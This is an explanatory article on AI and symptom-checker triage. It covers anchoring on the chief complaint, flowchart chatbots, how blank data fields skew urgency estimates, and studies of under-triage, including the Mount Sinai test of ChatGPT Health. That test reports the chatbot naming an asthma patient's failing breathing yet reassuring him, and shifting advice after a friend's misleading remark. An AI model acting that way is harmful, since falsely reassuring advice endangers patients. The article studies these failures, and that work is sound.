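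A model may also fail to ask for a missing fact because it settles for a guess. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), clinicians and a language model interviewed simulated psychiatric patients. When an interview had not clearly brought out the relevant information, the clinicians tended to withhold judgement, and they left about half of the assessment items unclear or unaddressed. The model gave a definite answer more often. The study was small, with 16 interviews, and it tested psychiatric intake rather than triage.

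### Answers the tool receives but doesn't use

Even when somebody asks the right questions and the patient answers them, the model can still go wrong. In the Oxford transcripts, one model based its reply on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the scenario. In two other conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant supplied more detail.

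In a September preprint, *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in emergency triage. They tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which are much newer than Oxford's. They used software to turn 425 emergency-department records into conversations between a nurse and a patient, and added 50 that clinicians had written. Each model assigned an Emergency Severity Index level five times, first after the opening four turns, which contain the chief complaint, and then after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the remaining turns.

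The researchers measured agreement with the correct levels by quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ w × observed) ÷ (Σ w × expected), where w = (model's level − correct level)²

"Observed" is the number of cases with each combination of levels, and "expected" is the number that chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Because the weight is squared, mistaking level 1 for level 5 counts 16 times as much as mistaking it for level 2.

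The models scored between 0.592 and 0.701 with the completed record. They did worse at every point in the conversations, and agreement barely improved after the first four turns. Claude, the best model on completed records, did worse later in the conversation than at the start.

Srirag and colleagues removed turns from the conversations to see which ones mattered. Deleting the opening changed the scores for the rest of the conversation, while deleting later turns changed almost nothing. When the researchers moved the opening to the end, the scores returned to normal once the model had read it. This suggests that the models rely on the complaint wherever it appears, and not only because it comes first, so "anchoring" is a slightly misleading name. Shuffling the turns also shifted the scores, so order has some influence.

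In another test, models and clinicians could commit to a level or wait for more of the conversation. Most models committed after a quarter or half of the later turns, while three expert clinicians generally waited longer. On the same 50 conversations, the best model scored 0.295 and every clinician scored at least 0.887, so the conversations did contain enough information to get the level right.

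The models did pick up some information from the later turns. They could work out a plausible chief complaint from those turns alone, and Claude and GPT-5.5 found more red flags in the urgent cases than in the minor ones. Yet in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the typical probability of the correct level fell to between a half and a sixth of its starting value as the conversation added evidence (surprisal, −ln p, rose by 0.74 to 1.82). The red-flag test and the probability test used different models, however, so the study doesn't show that any one model found the warning signs and then discounted them.

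Every model under-triaged level 1 patients at every point, and the models' answers clustered at levels 2 and 3. Letting the models reason at length before answering didn't improve their scores. A vote among several models would offer little protection, since they agreed with one another more than with the correct answer.

The gap may be narrower in a real department. Software wrote most of the conversations from cases whose triage level was already known, which may have made the level unusually clear to an experienced clinician. The nurse in the transcript had also already asked the questions, so the study can't show whether newer models are any better at drawing information out of a real patient. But it does suggest that a chatbot could ask every question a nurse would ask and still give the same advice it would have given after the first question.

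### Advice that patients don't take up

A correct recommendation helps only if the patient recognises it. In the Oxford study, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the Oxford researchers say that participants did not always notice or remember the right diagnosis when it appeared. *CARE-Bench* describes a related problem, in which a reply contains all the relevant medical content but can still leave a layperson unsure what to do now. A patient who reads about rest, fluids, a GP appointment and the emergency department in one message may reasonably pick the most convenient option.

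Some participants judged the advice by its tone. One explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately withheld information to test the model's suggestions against it later. This is a sensible way to check a stranger's expertise, but it makes accurate triage less likely.

People are sometimes right to ignore the tool, because the models often chose the wrong disposition even with the full scenario. Some participants also corrected a model that had misunderstood them. But members of the public consult the tool because they have little basis for telling good advice from bad.

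### Flowcharts as a remedy

An obvious remedy is to set the questions in advance, as telephone services have long done with scripts, instead of letting the language model choose them. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes TriageMD, a University of California San Diego chatbot that combines free conversation with 100 flowcharts from an American Medical Association guide for families. The study appeared in *Nature Health* in April 2026, according to the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review.

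The chatbot first collects the patient's age, sex and main concern. One component searches the chart descriptions for the closest matches and picks one. If no chart fits, the chatbot tells the patient to seek medical attention. A second component checks whether each reply is relevant and answers the question, whether the answer is yes or no, and whether the patient sounds sure. Only a definite yes or no moves the conversation to the next box on the chart. A third component puts the chart's wording into friendlier language.

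This design addresses two of the failures. The chart determines which questions the chatbot must ask, and a stray phrase such as "Saudi Arabia" can't divert the chatbot. Clinicians can also inspect the path a conversation took and edit the chart if they disagree with it.

In tests the chatbot picked the right chart 84.66% of the time and handled individual replies acceptably 99.10% of the time. Over a whole conversation, if a chart needs five answers and errors are independent, the chance of picking the right chart and handling all five replies acceptably is 0.8466 × 0.991⁵, or about 81%. A wrong chart may still lead to the right level of care, so this isn't an estimate of how often the advice is correct, which Liu and colleagues did not measure.

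The choice of chart is the weaker step, and it depends on the patient's opening statement. Some of the confusion between charts came from symptoms that often occur together, such as chest pain and breathlessness. If the tired man's first words lead to a chart for tiredness, the chatbot will follow it and cannot detect that it is the wrong chart. A chatbot guided by flowcharts can therefore have the same dependence on the chief complaint that Srirag and colleagues found in unguided models. NHS Pathways reduces this risk by first checking for some life-threatening conditions, whereas the San Diego chatbot goes straight from the main concern to a chart. Showing the patient the three closest matches would help, since the right chart was among them 95.29% of the time, but the patient would then have to choose.

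No patients took part in these tests. Liu and colleagues had four language models write the opening statements and gave them the name and description of the chart each statement should lead to, which a real patient wouldn't know. Vagueness lowered accuracy even with these artificial patients. The chatbot found the right chart for about 90% of the statements GPT-4o wrote but only about 80% of those from two other models, whose statements tended to be more generic. The test of *ALLMTS* (2026), another triage system built on a protocol, has a similar weakness because the publisher of the system's telephone guidelines also wrote the scenarios.

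Simulated patients are generally too helpful. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants, and the simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real ones. Their scores on that measure showed no relationship to real people's scores on the same scenarios. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that in customer-service conversations, 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29% of real people's. *The Average Patient* (2026) found that simulated psychiatric patients tend to report nearly every symptom at a middling level and vary 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents with the same total score, so they seldom have one severe symptom that they forget to mention.

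Real patients may omit important details unless somebody asks, so *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) adds vague symptom descriptions to a patient simulator. That should make the tests harder, although it can't replace a trial with people who are ill.

The San Diego tests did include vague replies, and the chatbot rarely mistook one for a definite answer. It treated about three-quarters of the weakly worded replies as uncertain, stayed at the same question and asked the patient to confirm. Liu and colleagues counted this as success, and it is safer than guessing. But a patient who doesn't know the answer the first time may not know it the second time either, and may tap "no" just to move on. Liu and colleagues suggest giving each question a third branch for uncertain answers, which could lead to a different question or to a clinician. The clinician would be a good choice for a patient who can't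 tell whether he is short of breath.

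## What happens to the recommendation when a data field is empty?

A patient who can't tell whether he is short of breath may leave the question blank, and the record rarely shows why. The triage tool still has to assign an urgency level, so its developers must decide how it should treat an empty field. That decision alone can determine whether the patient goes to hospital or stays at home.

### Four states behind one blank

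Suppose a form asks the tired man whether he gets breathless lying flat, a common sign of heart failure. If the form has only one box, to tick for "yes", an empty box can mean four things.

| State | What happened | What it says about the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Asked and absent | He said he slept flat without trouble | The sign is probably absent |
| Asked and unknown | He said he couldn't tell, because he spent the night in a chair | The sign may be present |
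| Not asked | The questions followed another branch, or the nurse ran out of time | Nothing yet, but somebody can still ask |
| No field exists | The tool has no question about lying flat | Nothing, and nobody can enter the answer |

When a patient is asked about breathlessness when lying flat, only a clear "no" is evidence against heart failure. "I couldn't tell" may even point towards it, since a man who sleeps in a chair may do so because it helps him breathe. A form that stores both replies as an empty box makes them impossible to tell apart.

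An "unknown" option distinguishes those two replies, but it doesn't help with a sign that has no field, such as the tired man's grey face.

### Why the value is missing

Statisticians sort missing data into three kinds, according to what affects the chance that a value is missing. In the table, x is the patient's true oxygen saturation and z is everything else in the record.

| Kind | Chance that x is missing | Triage example |
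|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | The same for everyone: P(missing \| x, z) = P(missing) | The battery in the finger clip runs out |
| Missing at random | Depends only on what is on the record: P(missing \| x, z) = P(missing \| z) | Nurses skip the measurement in young adults with ankle injuries, and the record shows the age and the injury |
| Missing not at random | Still depends on x after allowing for z | The clip gets no reading from cold fingers in patients whose circulation is failing, and their saturation tends to be low |

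The name "missing at random" is confusing because it describes gaps that follow a pattern, one that the rest of the record explains. A statistician can then estimate a missing reading from similar patients who have one. But if the clip fails mostly on the sickest patients, and the record doesn't show how sick they are, the similar patients with readings are healthier and the estimate will be too reassuring. A statistician can't tell from the data which situation applies, because the values needed to check are missing.

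In triage, it also matters whether a blank field helps to predict serious illness. Missingness is called informative when the absence of a value is itself evidence about the patient. A blank oxygen saturation field suggests good health in a 25-year-old with a sprained ankle, but possibly poor health in a grey-faced man of 74. If the field is blank because the oximeter's battery was flat, it isn't evidence about either patient.

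### How different tools treat a blank

If a rule engine has the rule "if oxygen saturation is below 92%, raise the urgency", an empty field typically doesn't trigger it, so the engine treats the patient as if the reading were normal. The developer has to write a separate rule to prevent this.

Vera Zúñiga's *Unknown is not normal* (2026) compared two ways of handling missing inputs in six clinical calculators, including HEART, a score for chest pain. The study used 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and left out each input with a probability of 30%. Treating the missing inputs as normal put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category. When the program instead prompted a simulated clinician for the missing facts that could change the category, the figure was 0.1%.

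The study deliberately made half the cases impossible to settle from the notes alone, so the 8.5% is not an estimate for real departments. Like some of the telephone studies, it also counts all patients in the denominator, which makes the rate look lower.

Statistical models usually need a value in every field. Filling a gap with an estimate is called imputation, and the simplest estimate is an average. In *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage*, Solaiman, Sebastian and Tobden (2026) replaced missing numbers with the average from the training data and missing labels with an "unknown" category. Oxygen saturation averaged 97% among the Lille emergency patients in *Development and Comparative Evaluation of Three Artificial Intelligence Models (NLP, LLM, JEPA)* (Lansiaux, Chazard and colleagues, 2025). If a tool filled the tired man's gap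 with that average, it would use 97% instead of his 91%.

A more careful method would predict his saturation from his fast pulse and breathing, which should give a lower figure. Multiple imputation repeats this prediction several times with different plausible values, so that the estimate reflects the uncertainty. Both methods still assume that the recorded data account for why the value is missing.

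The model can also receive a missing-value indicator, an extra input that marks the gap:

log odds of serious illness = a + b·x + c·m

Here x is the reading or its filled-in estimate, and m is 1 if the field was blank and 0 otherwise. During training the model learns c, which is how much a blank raises or lowers the risk. Some tree-based models, including the widely used XGBoost, can do something similar by learning which branch blanks should follow.

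The weakness of an indicator is that c describes the habits of the staff who produced the training data. If a hospital buys monitors that record saturation automatically, blanks become rare and mean something else, perhaps a loose cable. The model will keep applying the old value of c until somebody retrains it.

A language model that reads free text may have no data fields, so if nobody mentioned breathlessness, no empty field shows that the information is missing. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), which argues against letting these models make clinical decisions unsupervised, says they need to recognise that an unmentioned symptom may be one that nobody asked about, a skill it calls "reasoning from silence". It describes a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which leading models did not become more cautious as the histories became sparser.

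Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*. They deliberately included incomplete hospital records in their test and concluded that language models were more robust than conventional machine learning. Their best method, which showed GPT-4o similar past cases, reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.654, against 0.306 for logistic regression. But these scores combine complete and incomplete records, so they don't show how much less accurate either method becomes when a particular field is empty.

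Newer models can also identify missing information when their instructions let them ask about it. *PSEBench* (2026) gave models 1,362 reports of patient-safety incidents, each with a fact missing. The Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 families asked roughly one question per report on average, while three models specialised in medicine almost never asked. One small general model, Llama-3.1-8B, asked four or more questions about most reports but recovered few of the missing facts. Sorting incident reports differs from sorting patients, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model with medical training handles missing data more carefully.

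### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much the treatment of a blank can matter. Suppose that 2% of a tool's users are seriously ill, and that a certain sign is present in 70% of them and in 10% of everyone else. The figures are invented. Bayes' rule gives the risk after each answer:

risk = 0.02 × P(answer | serious) ÷ [0.02 × P(answer | serious) + 0.98 × P(answer | not serious)]

| Field | Calculation | Risk of serious illness |
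|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.014 ÷ (0.014 + 0.098) | 12.5% |
| Absent | 0.006 ÷ (0.006 + 0.882) | 0.7% |
| Blank, read as "absent" | Same as absent | 0.7% |
| Blank, read as "unknown" | The starting risk doesn't change | 2% |

If the tool escalates everyone whose estimated risk is at least 1%, the same patient with a blank field goes home under one coding and sees a clinician under the other.

Now suppose that the field is blank for 40% of seriously ill patients and 20% of the rest, perhaps because very sick people give up on the form. The blank itself is then evidence of serious illness, and a patient who skipped the question has a risk of 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.196), or 3.9%. That is nearly six times the risk implied by treating the blank as "absent".

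Of 10,000 users, 200 are seriously ill and 9,800 are not. The next table assumes that, in each group, the sign is equally common whether or not the field is blank.

| Treatment of blanks | Seriously ill patients sent home | Other patients escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Read as "absent" | 116 of 200 | 784 of 9,800 |
| Read as "unknown" | 36 of 200 | 2,744 of 9,800 |
| Staff obtain every missing answer | 60 of 200 | 980 of 9,800 |

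Treating blank fields as "unknown" saves 80 seriously ill patients from being sent home, but it also escalates 1,960 people who don't need it, or about 25 for each patient caught. Asking the missing question catches 56 of those 80 patients and adds only 196 unnecessary escalations, or 3.5 for each patient caught. Where somebody is available to ask, asking is the better use of clinicians' time.

Asking still misses the 24 seriously ill patients who don't have the sign. A patient who first skipped the question and then answered "no" has a risk of 24 ÷ (24 + 1,764), or 1.3%, which is above the threshold. But if the new answer overwrites the blank, the tool calculates a risk of 0.7% and sends the patient home. This is a reason to store both the blank and the answer, at least where past data show that blanks predict illness.

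### Records that reveal clinicians' suspicions

In hospital records, a blank often means that a clinician saw no reason to measure something. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) tested how well such decisions predict survival. They examined 272 common laboratory tests in the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. For 233 of the tests, the presence of an order was associated with the odds of surviving three years, regardless of the result. With so many patients, even a weak association can be statistically significant, so their comparison of predictive accuracy is more striking. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did.

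The hour of a blood test can be this informative because hospitals have routines. As *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains, staff usually take blood early in the morning so that results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. They may take blood at any hour from a patient who worries them. A test at three in the morning can therefore reflect a clinician's concern even if the result is normal.

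Sicker patients also tend to have fuller records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared 10,000 patients who had anaesthetics, using a standard grading of how ill patients are before surgery. Patients in class 4, who are much sicker than those in class 1, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. Blanks in these records suggest good health. The pattern may reverse at emergency department triage, because staff who are resuscitating a patient fill in the triage form later or not at all. A model trained on ward records could therefore underestimate how ill a patient with blank triage fields is.

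CONCERN, an early-warning system for hospital wards, deliberately uses such patterns. It is based on the idea that nurses who are uneasy about a patient check and write more often. The protocol by Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021), *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, describes the inputs. They include how often nurses record vital signs and add comments to them, when they withhold a medicine or give one prescribed for use as needed, how often they write notes, and what the notes contain.

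The software combines these inputs from the past 12 hours in a logistic regression, which the developers chose partly because clinicians wanted to understand the score. Staff see a green, yellow or red marker beside each patient's name. In previous tests on past records, CONCERN predicted deterioration about as well as a common score based on the vital signs themselves, but 42 hours earlier.

A year-long randomised trial followed, with results published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Hospital units, rather than individual patients, were randomly assigned to use CONCERN or not. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the trial covered 74 units and about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% on units with CONCERN and 0.95% on the others, a difference of one death for every 250 patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that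 the risk of death was more than 35% lower with CONCERN, hospital stays were more than half a day shorter, and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower.

Patients on CONCERN units were also about 25% more likely to move to intensive care. The protocol had listed unanticipated transfers as a harm the system should reduce. Since fewer patients died, the extra transfers may show that staff acted sooner, although the trial tested the score together with the staff's response to it. The trial is strong evidence that charting habits contain clinical judgement that others can act on.

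This evidence is weaker for triage because CONCERN needs hours of charting, and a triage nurse has written almost nothing yet. The signal also depends on nurses having some choice about what they record. If a hospital required a full entry every hour for every patient, a worried nurse's chart would look much more like everyone else's.

### What models lose without vital signs or history

Several recent studies remove information from a triage model and measure how much its predictions worsen. Solaiman and colleagues used data available in the first hour to predict death in hospital among 10,000 adults from an American emergency-department database. One version of the model received all the data, including laboratory tests, the patient's complaint and the nurse's acuity rating. The other received only vital signs, level of consciousness, and indicators of breathing and oxygen support.

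In *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (2025), Gaber, Shaik and colleagues gave language models 2,000 emergency cases with the patient's details and history, then the same cases with vital signs added. They compared the models' triage levels with the recorded ones.

AUPRC in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve. It is similar to AUROC but more sensitive to false alarms. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of patients who have the outcome, which is 0.12 for death and 0.45 for intensive care.

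| Study and outcome | Information removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solaiman and colleagues, death | Everything except vital signs and bedside checks | AUROC | 0.809 | 0.750 |
| Solaiman and colleagues, death | Everything except vital signs and bedside checks | AUPRC | 0.382 | 0.296 |
| Solaiman and colleagues, intensive care within 24 hours | Everything except vital signs and bedside checks | AUPRC | 0.815 | 0.719 |
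| Solaiman and colleagues, intensive care within 24 hours | Blood pressure, from the reduced model | AUPRC | 0.719 | 0.678 |
| Gaber and colleagues, exact triage level (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Vital signs | Accuracy | 64.4% | 62.2% |

When the model has only vital signs, its AUPRC for predicting deaths falls by nearly a quarter. Solaiman and colleagues call the drop in performance modest, but this seems larger than that. The fuller model's advantage came mostly from bedside observations, such as pain and the nurse's acuity rating, and less from laboratory tests, so part of what is lost when a record is "empty" is a nurse's opinion.

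Removing any single vital sign lowered the intensive-care model's performance less. Blood pressure mattered most, followed by temperature, breathing rate, heart rate and oxygen saturation. Removing oxygen saturation lowered performance by only 0.018. Vital signs overlap, so the others can partly make up for a missing one. These patients were also much sicker than those in an ordinary waiting room. 12% died and 45% went to intensive care within a day.

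Vital signs made surprisingly little difference to the language models' accuracy. Including them raised exact accuracy by 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points across four set-ups. On a more lenient measure, which in most cases also accepted a rating one level too urgent, including them lowered accuracy in three of the four, with the smallest model, Claude 3 Haiku, losing 5.65 points. All these models are old, and weaker models may have been unable to use the numbers.

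Another likely reason is that the histories came from hospital notes, so a clinician had already selected and worded them. Vital signs would add more to an account typed by the patient. The models' task was also to match the recorded level, usually 3 and sometimes 2, rather than to predict who would die. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* similarly found that language models could judge severity from real emergency-department conversations without vital signs. But it included only patients at the three least urgent levels of the Korean scale, and vital signs probably matter most for more urgent patients.

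In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) built 4,041 simulated triage conversations from emergency records to measure what patient history contributes. A simple statistical model predicted the acuity level after each answer. Its uncertainty started at 1.61 nats, the value for five equally likely levels (ln 5). After ten rounds of questions, its uncertainty was about 1.04 nats, and it matched the recorded level 59% of the time, compared with 42% for always guessing the most common level.

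When Zhu and colleagues had 11 language models question simulated patients, the models obtained only 58% to 68% of the available information after ten rounds. For medical history and medicines, the range was 43% to 57%. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, the two leading commercial models in the test, did no better than some small free ones.

These experiments may understate the harm from an unexpected blank. Solaiman and colleagues retrained their model each time they removed a vital sign, so it never relied on the missing field. A tool in clinical use has been trained with blood pressure readings and must then assess a patient who has no reading. Other studies exclude patients with missing data. Lansiaux and colleagues report that their best tool agreed exactly with senior clinicians on 90% of patients, but they required complete structured data, so the figure doesn't show how the tool would perform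 when a field is empty.

### Designing for blanks

The easiest improvement is to keep "unknown" separate from "absent" all the way to the recommendation. Vera Zúñiga's system does this in two steps. A language model reads the notes and marks each input as present, absent or unknown, with an exact quotation to support any finding. Ordinary code then calculates the lowest and highest scores that are still possible.

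The HEART score runs from 0 to 10 points, and 0 to 3 counts as low risk. Suppose a patient has 2 points so far and the only missing input is troponin, a blood marker of heart damage worth 0 to 2 points. The total could be from 2 to 4, so the patient could be at low or moderate risk, and the program prompts for the result. If the patient has 0 points so far, the total can't exceed 2. The patient is at low risk on this score whatever the troponin result, so the program doesn't prompt for it.

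Many forms instead make every field compulsory. That prevents blanks, but if a patient taps "no" just to move on, no later check can detect the false answer. Compulsory fields also take time. In Vera Zúñiga's simulation, asking for every missing input took 1.78 questions per case, and nearly half of those could not have changed the risk category. Asking only the questions that could change it took 0.92 per case and was equally accurate.

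Each extra question delays care for a patient who may be getting worse. A reasonable compromise is to require an answer only where it could change the recommendation, and to accept "unable to obtain" as an answer.

If nobody can supply the missing fact, the tool should give no recommendation. CONCERN, for example, shows a grey symbol and no score until a patient has 12 hours of history on the ward, so staff can't mistake a lack of data for a low risk.

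A hospital that compares triage systems on accuracy alone could choose the more dangerous one. Vera Zúñiga also tested a simulated clinician who sometimes didn't know the answer or got it wrong. In that test, the system that treated blanks as normal was 88.0% accurate, compared with 87.0% for the system that asked useful questions, because every refusal to make a recommendation counted as an error. But the system that treated blanks as normal under-triaged 8.4% of patients, compared with 0.3% for the other.

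A capable language model may manage much of this without the separate code. In the same study, Claude Opus 5.5 received the notes and a list of the inputs, and could ask questions. With a reliable clinician, it was 99.6% accurate and almost never answered too early. With the unreliable one, its accuracy fell to 83.5%. In 2.7% of those cases it chose a category before the facts determined it, which the code never did.

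The list of inputs probably helped, since it showed the model what might be missing. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) gives models a similar hint in its multiple-choice test, which removes a question's context and adds "There is not enough information to answer this question" as an option. A patient typing into a chatbot provides neither, so the paper's open-ended test is closer to triage. In that test, the reply must acknowledge the gap, express suitable uncertainty or ask a question.

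A tool that declined to make a recommendation whenever facts were missing would decline very often. Vera Zúñiga applied five of the calculators to 584 published case reports, and only 52% contained enough information to determine the risk category. For HEART, only 13% did. Case reports are usually more detailed than triage notes.

If the tool asks for the missing data and doesn't get it, it can assume the most serious category that the known facts still allow. In the simulation with the unreliable clinician, this rule over-triaged between 9.6% and 12.9% of patients. An emergency department can correct some of this over-triage by having a nurse reassess the patient. Someone using an app alone at night has no nurse, so a response of "not enough information" is safe only if the app also connects them to a clinician or sends them to the more urgent service.

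## How often do public triage tools underrate an emergency?

A patient at home may well delay care if a triage tool says a dangerous asthma attack can wait two days. Researchers have measured this kind of error, called under-triage, for more than a decade and have found rates from about 5% to more than half of emergencies. Much of the variation depends on which emergencies they chose, what form the tool's answer had to take, and how much information the people who set the correct answer had.

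### Symptom checkers before chatbots

Most of these tests use vignettes, which are written patient cases with an agreed correct answer. Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, repeated an American test from 2015 to find out whether symptom checkers had improved. Both tests used the same 45 vignettes, split equally among emergencies, cases that needed a doctor less urgently, and cases that needed only self-care. The median app chose the right level for 59.1% of its cases in 2015 and 55.8% in 2020.

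Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the errors became more dangerous. Among apps that could recommend all three levels, the share of emergencies rated too low rose from 21% in 2015 to 43% in 2020. The apps would still have told most of the missed patients to see a doctor, but too late. They recommended self-care for only 3% of emergencies in 2020. Turnover among the apps may explain part of the decline, since only eight of the 15 apps from 2015 were still available, and five of those eight had improved their overall accuracy.

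The median layperson, judging the same vignettes without an app, recognised 73% of the emergencies, compared with 52% for the median app in 2020. Apps also got the urgency wrong in 88 of the 234 cases where they listed the correct diagnosis first.

Results also vary with the illness. Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, reviewed ten studies and found that average triage accuracy ranged from 48.8% to 90.1%. In two, the apps handled emergencies better than milder cases. In a third, on eye conditions, the WebMD symptom checker correctly triaged 39% of emergencies and 88% of non-emergencies.

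### Tests with real patients

The most reassuring result comes from *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center* (Meer, Rahm and colleagues, 2024), in which 2,543 adults at a Swiss hospital completed a symptom checker on a tablet before staff assessed them. The tool, SMASS pathfinder, has questionnaires for 125 common complaints. If a patient answers "unclear" to five or more questions, it tells them to consult a doctor immediately instead of giving targeted advice.

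Three panels of doctors then reviewed the advice:

1. One doctor from panel A set an acceptable range of urgency for each case. The tool's advice fell below that range for 210 patients (8.3%).
2. Both doctors on panel B reviewed those 210 cases, and 50 still counted as under-triaged.
3. Five doctors on panel C judged whether the advice in those 50 cases had probably put life or health at risk. They never agreed unanimously that it had, but a majority thought so in four cases.

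Meer and colleagues conclude that the tool is safe. Under the majority rule, the upper 95% confidence bound for dangerous under-triage was 0.36% of all patients.

This rate is low partly because, under the main criterion, a case counted as dangerous only if all eight doctors who saw it thought the advice was too mild or harmful. Meer and colleagues compare their result with a German study of another symptom checker, which under-triaged 34 of 378 emergency-department patients, or about 9%. That is close to panel A's 8.3%, but the German researchers, who made no allowance for disagreement between raters, classed 20 of their patients (5.3%) as potentially in danger, compared with 0.16% in Switzerland under the majority rule.

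A bigger limitation is that panels A and B read only the report that the symptom checker had compiled from the patient's own answers. Meer and colleagues chose this because triage in primary care usually has to rely on symptoms alone. Panel C also received the hospital's discharge reports, but only for the 50 cases that the other panels had passed on. If the tired man had reported tiredness and denied being breathless, panel A could reasonably have accepted mild advice, and nobody would then have compared that advice with his oxygen saturation of 91%.

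The study is therefore good evidence that the tool responds sensibly to what patients enter, but weak evidence about what they leave out. It also excluded patients who needed immediate lifesaving treatment and those who couldn't use a tablet, and only about 11% of the department's visitors took part. The first author founded and runs the company that makes the tool, although an independent statistician analysed the data.

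An early comparison with chatbots used data from only 37 emergency-department patients. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* reports that Ada gave unsafe triage advice for five patients, WebMD for seven, ChatGPT 4.0 for eight and ChatGPT 3.5 for 15. Those chatbots are now several generations old.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, began testing it two days later. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 30 cases in two versions each (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). One version contained only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results.

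The researchers then made 16 versions of each of the 60 vignettes. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as poor insurance, and whether the vignette included a misleading remark, such as a friend's opinion that the symptoms were nothing serious. This gave 960 responses, each from a new conversation.

Three physicians set the correct answers on a four-level scale. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The other half had a single correct answer:

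| Correct level | Vignettes | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% |
| C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 76.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health did worst at the two ends of the scale. It over-triaged in 83 of 128 responses at level A and under-triaged in 33 of 64 at level D, the 52% figure the study is known for. In all 33, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

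The 64 emergency responses involved only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The asthma patient was 36, wheezing, and had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. In the fuller version, the patient's blood carbon dioxide was also slightly high. Fast breathing during an asthma attack normally lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests the patient is tiring and may soon be unable to breathe adequately.

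ChatGPT Health's explanation identified the danger, calling the result "an early sign you're not ventilating well". Yet it advised waiting for a doctor's appointment in 13 of the 16 responses to this version, and reassured the patient that he was "still speaking in full sentences". A nurse would also notice whether a patient could finish a sentence, but normal speech shouldn't outweigh evidence that his breathing is failing.

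The chatbot also under-triaged ketoacidosis more often when it had laboratory results. It did so in five of the 16 responses that included them, sometimes because the results looked mild, and in none of the 16 without them. Across both illnesses, it under-triaged in 18 of 32 responses with measurements and 15 of 32 without, a difference small enough to be chance. For patients who could stay at home, the same kind of information clearly helped, cutting over-triage from 95% to 34%. The chatbot seems to have treated mildly abnormal results in an emergency as reassuring, much as a negative throat test rightly is for someone with a sore throat.

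Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. None of ChatGPT Health's 128 responses under-triaged them. Adding these responses to the main test lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure estimates how often the chatbot under-triages real users' emergencies, because the researchers did not choose the six emergencies to match the mix that users have. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) mentions the success with textbook cases but not that the "more than half" in its announcement comes from two illnesses.

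The misleading remarks affected the chatbot's recommendations only in cases where two triage levels were acceptable. In those cases, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with a remark and 8 of 240 without one. Thirty of the 32 shifted recommendations were still within the acceptable range, so the test gives stronger evidence that a friend's opinion can influence the chatbot than that this influence causes harm. The study found no significant effect of race or sex, but it was too small to rule one out.

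ChatGPT Health can also display a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with messages about a 27-year-old who had thought about an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none when it also included normal blood results, which don't make an overdose less likely.

The researchers added more scenarios, bringing the total to 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared for four. These were one of the six in which the patient had a method in mind and three of the eight in which the patient didn't. In Mount Sinai's announcement, senior author Girish Nadkarni described the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". With so few vignettes, the inversion could be due to chance. The effect of the blood results is harder to dismiss, since the two versions described the same patient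 with the same suicidal thoughts.

### The replication at Macquarie University

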